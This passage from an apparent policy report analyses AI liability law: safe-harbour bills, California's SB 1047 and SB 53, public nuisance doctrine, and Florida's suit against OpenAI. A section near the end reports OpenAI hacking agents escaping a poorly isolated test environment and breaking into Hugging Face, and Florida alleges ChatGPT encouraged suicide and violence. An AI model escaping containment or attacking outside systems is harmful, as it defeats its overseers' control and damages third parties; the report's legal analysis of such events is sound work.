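| Complete defence | The developer proves that the agent was certified and wins, unless the law makes an exception for what its managers did |
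| Immunity from suit | The judge dismisses the case at the start, perhaps before the families learn of the March discovery |

Negligence law already treats compliance with safety practices as evidence of care. A presumption of care matters more when the evidence is thin, for example if engineers never find the flaw that caused a blackout and the victims' families can point only to the blackout itself.

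Most proposals make an exception to immunity for reckless or intentional misconduct. Managers who knew about the break-ins and postponed the repair may well have been reckless, but the families would need the company's internal records to prove it. Plaintiffs usually get such records only after a judge has refused to dismiss the case, so the exception may be hard to use.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

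Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally offered a complete defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" would have certified AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have been liable only for intentional misconduct.

The state attorney general would have chosen the certifiers after reviewing their plans for auditing developers and reducing risks such as biological weapons and escaped models. A certifier could have lost its position for misleading the attorney general, systematically ignoring its plan, losing its independence from the industry, or certifying a model that then caused significant harm.

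The defence also covered companies that merely used a certified model. The committee imagined a company that notices serious faults in certified driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered anything from the company or the developer.

Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill. Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, also opposed the bill even though it would have protected their members. They objected to its vague standards and to the industry's small role in certification.

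McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that applied only to developers, but the bill still stalled when a committee held it on 23 May 2025, according to BillTrack50.

When the bill returned in 2026, it had no liability shield. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several AI safety groups as supporters of the bill, which TechNet still opposed. The Senate approved the final version 37 to 0 and the Assembly 53 to 4, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

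Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and participation is voluntary for developers. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the rules for designating "independent verification organizations". These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. In a later lawsuit, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

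The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out when they opposed the original bill that a court could already consider an audit. A developer therefore gains little legal protection by volunteering for one, though it may still reassure customers.

### The RISE Act, Ball's plan and Illinois's SB 3444

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers when a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other professional uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The professional could still be liable for malpractice. The act would cover mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis, but would not protect a developer whose model helped a terrorist. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse in early January 2027.

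Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the White House, proposed broader protection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that volunteered and met a high standard of care. Certification would protect them from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. The families in the blackout case could still sue, because nobody misused the agent.

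Illinois's SB 3444 is the only one of these proposals aimed specifically at catastrophes. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026 (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*). The bill would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a qualifying agreement with a federal agency.

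| Proposal | What the developer must do | Who certifies | Which claims victims lose | What removes the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, as introduced | Get its model certified | Private bodies chosen by the attorney general | Personal injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct, or loss of the certificate before the injury |
| RISE Act | Publish how the model performs and is meant to behave, and tell professionals about known failures | Nobody | Errors in professional work for clients | Recklessness or wilful misconduct, or failing to keep the documents up to date |
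| Ball's plan | Meet a private body's standard of care | Private bodies licensed by the government | Misuse by customers | Reckless or deceptive conduct, or the certifier losing its licence |
| SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and transparency report, or take the EU or federal route | Nobody, if the developer only publishes | Critical harms | Intentional or reckless conduct |

SB 3444 would protect developers only when the harm is large enough. If a blackout killed 99 people and did little other damage, an ordinarily careless developer would owe their families full compensation, but if it killed 100, the developer would owe nothing. Developers would therefore have the least financial reason to prevent the worst accidents.

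OpenAI supported SB 3444, but Anthropic backed SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety plans and make them liable for certain harms to children (Fortune, 2026). Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly).

Illinois legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year and gives them no protection from suits in return. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. Only state officials could enforce the requirements, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, so victims would still rely on ordinary tort law.

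### Anti-terrorism technology and vaccines

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress worried that companies would not sell anti-terrorism products for fear of being sued if an attack succeeded anyway. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security review such a product and limit the seller's liability to an amount of insurance that the department sets. It also rules out punitive damages. If the product passes a stricter review, the seller can avoid liability altogether unless it committed fraud or wilful misconduct in its application.

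The department has approved hundreds of products and services, including explosives detectors and stadium security. This shows that companies value the protection, but many might have sold the same products without it.

Evidence about safety is even scarcer, because the protection applies only if the department declares an attack an act of terrorism. After a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed dozens of people at a concert in 2017, the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, sued more than 1,000 victims. It asked the courts to rule that the act barred their claims because MGM had hired an approved security company for the concert. MGM later agreed to pay up to $800 million to settle, so no court decided the question.

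The vaccine programme has a longer record. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court recounted how suits over a combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from a total of nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

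Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. People injured by a covered vaccine must apply to the fund before they can sue the manufacturer, but they do not have to prove carelessness. The fund has paid more than $5 billion. In *Bruesewitz*, the Court held that the 1986 law also bars claims that a vaccine should have had a safer design.

Suits against manufacturers fell sharply under the programme, and enough companies stayed in the market to suggest that liability had been a large part of the problem. The country still ran short of several childhood vaccines around 2001, because of production problems and because more companies had left the market.

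Vaccines did not become more dangerous after a 1986 law gave manufacturers more protection from lawsuits. In the 1990s, a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one. Regulators still had to approve every vaccine before sale, and the 1986 law required doctors to report certain injuries. Such reports helped reveal that a rotavirus vaccine introduced in 1998 could cause bowel obstructions, and its maker withdrew it the following year.

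Frontier developers do not need this kind of approval before releasing a model. The AI proposals also do not replace the compensation that victims would lose, whereas the SAFETY Act normally requires insurance and the vaccine programme has a compensation fund. The argument that protection from suits is needed to maintain supply is weak too, because developers are releasing frontier models quickly without a safe harbour.

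### Clear standards against weak certifiers

Supporters of certification argue that developers need to know in advance what the law requires. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the original bill for offering predictability without heavy-handed regulation, but warned against deciding too early who should judge a company's good faith.

A developer with $5 billion, like the one in Ramakrishnan's example, might not buy the advanced safety programme if it doubted that a jury would then clear it of liability. A safe harbour that required the programme would remove that doubt, and the developer would buy it.

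The same safe harbour would make a richer developer less careful. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay for the whole disaster would adopt the comprehensive programme, but if the advanced programme gave it a complete defence, it would adopt only that. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made a similar objection to SB 813, warning that the bill would set a ceiling on safety and encourage a "check-the-box" approach.

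A safe harbour could also encourage testing, since developers would have less reason to fear that plaintiffs would use the results against them. But the committee thought SB 813's original shield would discourage testing by companies that used certified models. These companies would lose protection only for intentional misconduct, so they would be better off not examining a model's dangers. A better rule would protect a developer that finds a flaw and promptly fixes or reports it, and withdraw protection from one that ignores the flaw, as the managers in the blackout example did.

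Certifiers are another weak point, because if developers can choose among several, each certifier has a reason to lower its standards to win business. Under Ball's plan, developers would lose their protection if their certifier lost its licence, which would give them a reason to avoid lax certifiers. The same rule might also make the government reluctant to punish a certifier used by several of the largest AI companies.

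Standards can also go out of date. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813 in 2026, argued that technical requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect, and wanted an expert commission to keep them current. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven commissioners could know enough about every use of AI, and the final law dropped the commission. An outdated standard does limited damage if an audit is only evidence, because a plaintiff can tell the jury what the standard missed, but if the audit is a complete defence, victims would bear the losses until the standard is updated.

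### Federal bills and state tort claims

Congress can preempt, or override, state AI laws, but as of early December 2026 it has not passed a general law doing so. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has opposed each federal attempt at preemption since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026)).

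In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

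Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it awaiting action in two House committees, and it too will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still enforce "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers.

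Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, so the families in the blackout case could probably still sue. But the bill does not mention tort claims, and developers could exploit that gap. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state "requirements" for medical devices also covered duties under state tort law. If the families claimed that the developer should have disclosed the March discovery, the developer might argue that they were trying to impose a new disclosure requirement. The families could answer that the duty to warn is much older than AI.

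A state version of the ARCH Act would be less certain to survive the federal bill, because it would target frontier developers. But strict liability for a catastrophe does not require a company to disclose, audit or report anything, so it seems to fall outside the three areas. The bill would more clearly threaten the disclosure rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Plaintiffs might then be unable to cite violations of those rules as evidence of carelessness, but they could cite the safety framework that the bill would require large developers to publish and follow.

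The FRONTIER Act would give developers no safe harbour, but it would protect the auditors that the largest developers would have to hire. If a catastrophic risk materialised in a model that a licensed auditor had assessed, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless auditor could lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. Congress could better protect victims' claims against the developer by adding a sentence that expressly preserves state tort law.

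## The liability provisions of California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to avoid causing a catastrophe. The state could have sued those that didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, and SB 53, the law he signed in 2025, left out the reasonable care requirement.

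Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* calls the Center for AI Safety Action Fund the bill's most important co-sponsor. Dan Hendrycks, the computer scientist who led the group, thought there was an 80% chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk in the coming years.

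### What the final text required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, state officials could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. In 2024, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million. If that price had halved, a developer could have trained a model with almost 2 × 10^26 operations without the bill covering it.

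The bill addressed critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. A harm did not count if it came from information that an AI model provided but an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. For example, deaths from an outbreak would not have counted if the terrorists who caused it had learned from the model only what was in a public textbook.

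Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy it controlled
- write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol that included tests for critical harm

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation, the developer also had to:

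- assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm
- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them
- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place
- take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it

If the model still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have released it. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

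### Who could have sued

Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking these safety rules. The bill would have let employees ask a court to stop retaliation against them for reporting dangers, but it gave injured people no new right to sue. It did not change their existing rights, so the families in the outbreak case could still have sued for negligence.

The bill would have made the families' negligence suit easier to win. A violation would have been strong evidence of carelessness. The developer would have had to keep its test results for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards, so the families' lawyers could have requested them. The traceability duty would have helped the families prove causation, especially for hosted models whose developers might otherwise keep few records.

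The bill also listed four things for a court to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks

None of these factors was conclusive. The list applied to suits by the attorney general, but a judge hearing a private negligence case could also have used it.

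In a suit by the attorney general, but not one by a private plaintiff, a court could have made a developer's affiliates pay too if the developer had unreasonably arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability. That would have made it harder for a large company to move its riskiest research into a subsidiary with few assets.

### The penalty on a $200 million model

The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. If that computing power cost $200 million, the developer would have owed up to $20 million for the first violation and up to $60 million for each later one.

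These penalties depended on the cost of the model, not the size of the harm. In the outbreak case, with its $10 billion in losses, a first penalty of $20 million would have been 0.2% of the damage. At a 2% risk of catastrophe, a developer's expected penalty would have been only $400,000, too little on its own to justify even Ramakrishnan's $10 million basic safety programme.

Damages under SB 1047 would have mattered much more than penalties. The bill would have let the attorney general seek compensatory and punitive damages, but it did not specify whose losses they would cover or whether victims would receive the money. It would have sent the penalties to a state law enforcement fund.

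### Anthropic's objections and the August amendments

Anthropic opposed the July version of SB 1047 but offered to support the bill if legislators made many changes. In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the state should not prescribe safety measures and punish companies for not following them. It wanted developers to publish their own safety plans and to "share liability" if a weak plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model.

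Anthropic contrasted AI with a laptop that a terrorist uses to plan an attack. The laptop's manufacturer can't realistically prevent such use, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse. The company described the bill as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify existing tort law.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee adopted many of Anthropic's changes in August. The table compares the July text with the version that the legislature passed. Its description of the July text comes from Anthropic and from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed the bill.

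| Provision | July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | Must give "reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Must meet the developer's duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
| Penalties after harm | Up to 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | The same |
| Penalties before harm | Available even if nobody had been hurt | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
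| Court orders | Could include shutting down or deleting the model | Injunctions, with no mention of deletion |
| Statement about the model's risks | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no mention of perjury |
| State agency | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve rules written by an existing agency |
| Responsibility for fine-tuned copies | Stays with the original developer unless the fine-tuner uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The fine-tuner must also spend more than $10 million to take over responsibility |

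The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" brought the bill closer to negligence law. A developer that had tried hard to make its model safe could cite those efforts even if it could not give assurance that they had succeeded.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that binding rules for auditors might bring back some of the prescriptive regulation it had opposed.

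Removing the perjury penalty settled one of the angriest disputes over the bill. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener (2024) replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that perjury had to be wilful but objected that officers would have to swear to guesses about uncertain risks.

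### Whether the bill created new liability

Wiener argued that the bill added little to the liability developers already faced. Anyone harmed by a model of any size could sue its developer under existing tort law, whereas only the attorney general could sue under the bill, and only over the largest models.

Some legal scholars, including van der Merwe and colleagues, had a similar view of existing law. Bryan Choi wrote in the online legal magazine Lawfare that courts did not need to wait for legislation to hear such suits. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, called the bill an important first step but thought it should have made developers strictly liable.

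Andreessen Horowitz disagreed with Wiener. It pointed out that contracts between developers and users often prevent negligence claims for purely financial loss. It also objected that the bill would impose expensive new duties, such as annual audits, and give the attorney general much stronger remedies than tort law does.

The contract argument is weak for catastrophes, because a stranger who dies in an epidemic has not agreed to the developer's terms of service, and her death is not a purely financial loss. But Andreessen Horowitz was right that the state's powers were new, because tort law does not require a company to hire an auditor, publish a safety plan or report an incident within 72 hours.

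Wiener also said that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, but the final text allowed penalties for a violation that caused any death, bodily injury, property damage or theft. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* likewise said that fines required a critical harm, but the penalty clause does not mention one. A developer that had broken one of the bill's rules could therefore have faced a penalty after a near miss.

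### Immature science and federal authority

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, thought the bill was premature. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that no standardised test could reliably show whether a model might cause a critical harm. Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, complained that the bill required companies to meet standards that "don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

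Anthropic agreed that the science was immature, but saw this as a reason to rely on liability instead of detailed rules. A developer could try new methods and be held liable only if they failed badly. This makes sense as long as a jury can later decide what was reasonable, and the bill's comparison with other developers would have given jurors a starting point. If all the developers had weak protocols, however, the comparison would have made those protocols look reasonable.

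In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) objected that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models. It argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with threats such as biological weapons and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener responded that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

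Anthropic accepted that federal regulation might be better in theory but doubted Congress would act in time. More than two years later, the FRONTIER Act is still in committee.

Lofgren and OpenAI also warned that companies might leave California. Wiener replied that moving would not exempt them, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz noted that the text contained no such rule, and the final version did not contain one either.

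Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in another letter but said "substantial problems" remained.

### Whether it would have ended open-weight release

Lofgren predicted that developers would stop publishing their models' weights if they could be liable for how others used them. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but said it would gradually phase out open-source AI. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, called the proposal "troubling" because it might concentrate the technology in a few big companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.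 Mozilla (2024) published a letter warning of harm to researchers and small businesses that depend on open-source technology.

The bill would not have affected the open models available at the time. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. The shutdown rule would not have banned open models either, because the final text applied only to copies under the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz had read the July text as requiring developers to be able to shut down models they no longer controlled.

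Publishing the weights of larger models would have been harder. If Meta had spent $200 million on computing power for a model that exceeded the threshold and wanted to publish its weights, its protocol would have had to explain how it tested for the effects of later modifications. Because users could strip out the safeguards, Meta would have needed to know what the model could do without them. Meta could have published the weights if the unprotected model gave would-be terrorists no significant help, but it would probably have had to keep them private if the model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon.

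Mowshowitz defended this result, telling Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped." His argument is convincing for a model that helps people make biological weapons, but less so for one that mostly helps defenders find software flaws. Understanding AI doubted that the July text would let a company weigh such benefits. The final text's "reasonable care" standard gave developers a better argument for weighing them, as in a negligence suit.

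The final text also defined "derivative" oddly. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude most attempts to strip out safeguards. The attorney general could have argued that the original model had still materially enabled the harm, but a developer's lawyers would have had ample room to dispute the claim.

Lofgren's prediction was therefore too sweeping, but cautious lawyers might have advised against some releases that the bill allowed. The bill would have made developers' existing duty of care much harder to ignore by requiring them to test for the danger and keep the results.

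### The votes and the veto

The Senate approved an early version of the bill 32 to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The final version passed the Assembly 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate 30 to 9 the next day (encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting (Newsom, 2024).

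He did not accept all the opponents' arguments. He rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve and said that California might well need its own rules if Congress failed to act. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's veto message did not criticise the duty of reasonable care or the attorney general's power to seek damages. His complaint that the bill left out smaller models was an argument for broadening it. People harmed by a smaller model could already sue for negligence, but the bill would have given the state no powers over that model's developer.

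### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and other experts, which recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 to include disclosure rules based on the group's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

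SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirements for a published safety framework and incident reports, along with its protection for whistleblowers. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law dropped the general duty to take reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the attorney general's power to sue for damages. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with $20 million under SB 1047 for a first violation involving a model that cost $200 million to train.

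Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* reports that SB 53 does not impose "downstream liability" on developers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, but he signed SB 53, which focuses on the largest companies.

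Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Victims can still cite a developer's broken promises but cannot count on the detailed test records or traceability that SB 1047 would have required.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising it for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. But in its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone might let companies adopt very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. It had also wanted stronger incentives, and suggested greater liability for catastrophes as one of them.

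### After the Hugging Face break-in

Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which Wiener called a mistake.

SB 1047 might have required OpenAI to alert the state before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the bill, safety incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI staff saw signs in late May that an agent had reached the internet. If that met the definition and the model was large enough to be covered, OpenAI would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours, about five weeks before the break-in.

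The attorney general could also have sought a penalty without proving $500 million of damage, but would still have had to prove a violation. The rules on release did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI would have argued that its tests were exempt. The attorney general could have replied that testing hacking agents in a poorly isolated environment was not reasonable, or relied on the separate duty to take care before training began.

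In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State lawmakers questioned AI executives in October and called for "comprehensive" safeguards, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley 2026).

On 7 December Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the act would limit how much computing power the five fastest-moving developers could devote to AI that improves itself, and require independent checks of their monthly safety reports. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of bills, announced the same day,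 that includes emergency shutdown plans, an idea also found in SB 1047.

These measures would regulate developers before they cause harm, an approach Anthropic resisted in 2024. Bonta is relying on much older law, including public nuisance, to address the harm that OpenAI's agents have already done.

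## Public nuisance suits against AI developers

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. Florida and California both sued OpenAI on this ground in 2026. The claim is useful to governments because they can bring it without naming an injured person and can ask a judge to stop a danger before it kills anyone. Courts have long applied it to blocked roads and polluted rivers, but they disagree about whether it covers commercial products.

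### What a government has to prove

If a company stores explosives in the middle of a city, nobody has an injury to sue over in negligence until something explodes. But the Second Restatement gives this kind of storage as an example of a public nuisance, so the city could ask a judge to order the company to move the explosives.

The city would have to show that the explosives interfere with a right common to the public, such as safety in the streets. Many private injuries don't necessarily amount to a public one. If a company sells faulty ladders to a thousand people, each buyer has a claim, but the company has not interfered with a public right.

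The interference must also be unreasonable. Under the Second Restatement, a judge can consider whether the conduct significantly affects public health or safety, whether it breaks a law, and whether it is ongoing and the defendant knows its effects. The government must prove that the defendant helped cause the interference but need not connect the defendant to a particular victim.

The main remedy is a court order to stop the conduct or to abate the nuisance by removing the danger or paying for its removal. Such an order could work against a judgment-proof developer. A company with $5 billion may ignore the threat of a $200 billion judgment, but it would have to obey an order to isolate its test environment. But the government must learn of the danger in time and convince a judge that it is serious.

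Attorneys general and many cities and counties can sue. A private plaintiff can sue only if its injury differs in kind from the public's. If a company pollutes a bay, for example, people who fish there for a living can usually sue over their lost income, but people who can no longer swim there cannot. Hugging Face could argue that its clean-up costs were a special injury, which might let it avoid the dispute over whether those costs count as property damage.

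### Tobacco, guns, lead paint and opioids

| Industry | Who sued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | States, which pleaded nuisance among other claims | 1998 settlement worth about $206 billion to 46 states over 25 years |
| Guns | Chicago, for $433 million | Illinois's supreme court rejected the claim in 2004 |
| Lead paint | Rhode Island | The state's supreme court overturned a jury verdict in 2008 |
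| Lead paint | Ten California cities and counties | $1.15 billion order, which an appeals court cut back; settled in 2019 for $305 million |
| Opioids | Oklahoma, against Johnson & Johnson | $465 million order, which the state's supreme court overturned in 2021 |
| Opioids | Two Ohio counties, against three pharmacy chains | $650 million order; the state's supreme court rejected the legal theory in 2024 |

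The California lead paint case is the best precedent for governments. The manufacturers had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it could poison children. The appeals court treated that promotion as the wrongful act, not the manufacture or sale of the paint. It held the companies responsible only for houses built before 1951, because the evidence of later promotion was weaker. The cities and counties did not have to show whose paint was on which wall. The same approach would help a state facing many small AI crimes that nobody can trace to one model.

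Rhode Island's supreme court rejected a similar claim. It saw the poisonings as injuries to individual children, not interference with a public right, and noted that the companies no longer controlled the paint when it did harm. Oklahoma's supreme court reasoned similarly in the opioid case and worried that manufacturers could remain liable for their products forever. The Ohio court relied on a statute that had replaced nuisance claims about products with the state's products liability law, so its ruling matters less in states without such a statute.

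The Illinois court doubted that the public had a right to be free from the risk that some people would misuse a legal product. It also thought the criminals' acts made the gun companies' conduct too remote a cause of the harm. Developers whose models help terrorists would make the same argument. Congress ended most of the remaining suits against gun makers with its 2005 shield law.

Defendants have paid far more in settlements than courts have ordered them to pay. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the state's nuisance claim against the tobacco companies in 1997, a year before the national settlement. Opioid companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion, despite the rulings in Oklahoma and Ohio. A company facing a claim for a whole state's costs has good reason to settle even if it would probably win.

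Governments are now bringing public nuisance claims against social media companies. In November 2024 a federal judge in California let school districts pursue most of their nuisance claims over students' mental health. New Mexico won $375 million in penalties from Meta in March 2026 under the state's consumer protection law, but its nuisance claim went to a judge separately.

### Whether judges should regulate products this way

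In 1993 a federal appeals court refused to apply nuisance law to asbestos in a school. The court warned that if nuisance law covered products, it would "devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". A government could sue over a dangerous product without proving a defect, and a judge could then redesign an industry through an injunction. Companies would not know in advance what the law required.

Supporters reply that governments have always used nuisance law against dangers that legislators had not foreseen. Judges can order a company to stop a particular practice or clean up after it, without banning the product. Legislators can also overrule judges, as Congress did for guns. And if the government does not sue over a harm that affects millions of people, perhaps nobody will.

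The reply is more convincing when the defendant did something specific and wrong, as the lead paint companies did by promoting a product they knew to be poisonous, than when the complaint is that a legal product has bad effects on society. Relying on settlements is another weakness, because they set no precedent and can take many years to reach. The California lead paint case took 19 years, so a government facing a fast-moving danger would need a temporary order early in the case.

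### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four allege violations of the state's consumer protection law, including one based on federal rules about children's data. The others are:

- negligence
- gross negligence
- strict liability for defective design
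- strict liability for failure to warn
- fraudulent misrepresentation, against OpenAI only
- public nuisance

Florida alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters, addicted teenagers and weakened its users' ability to think. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the Florida State University shooting, which the state is also investigating in a separate criminal inquiry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

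The two strict liability counts are products liability claims, not claims about an abnormally dangerous activity. A court would have to find that ChatGPT is a product and that it was defective or lacked adequate warnings. Florida argues that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to suggest self-harm or violence. It also argues that the risk of human extinction, which OpenAI has warned about, outweighs ChatGPT's benefits. The extinction argument is weak because a design defect must have caused the injury in the suit, and extinction has not happened.

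Florida's nuisance count relies on the conduct described in the other nine counts, and the state defines a nuisance as any "annoyance to the community or harm to public health". Florida wants the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in the state a nuisance, grant an injunction and award money. It also seeks punitive damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer protection law.

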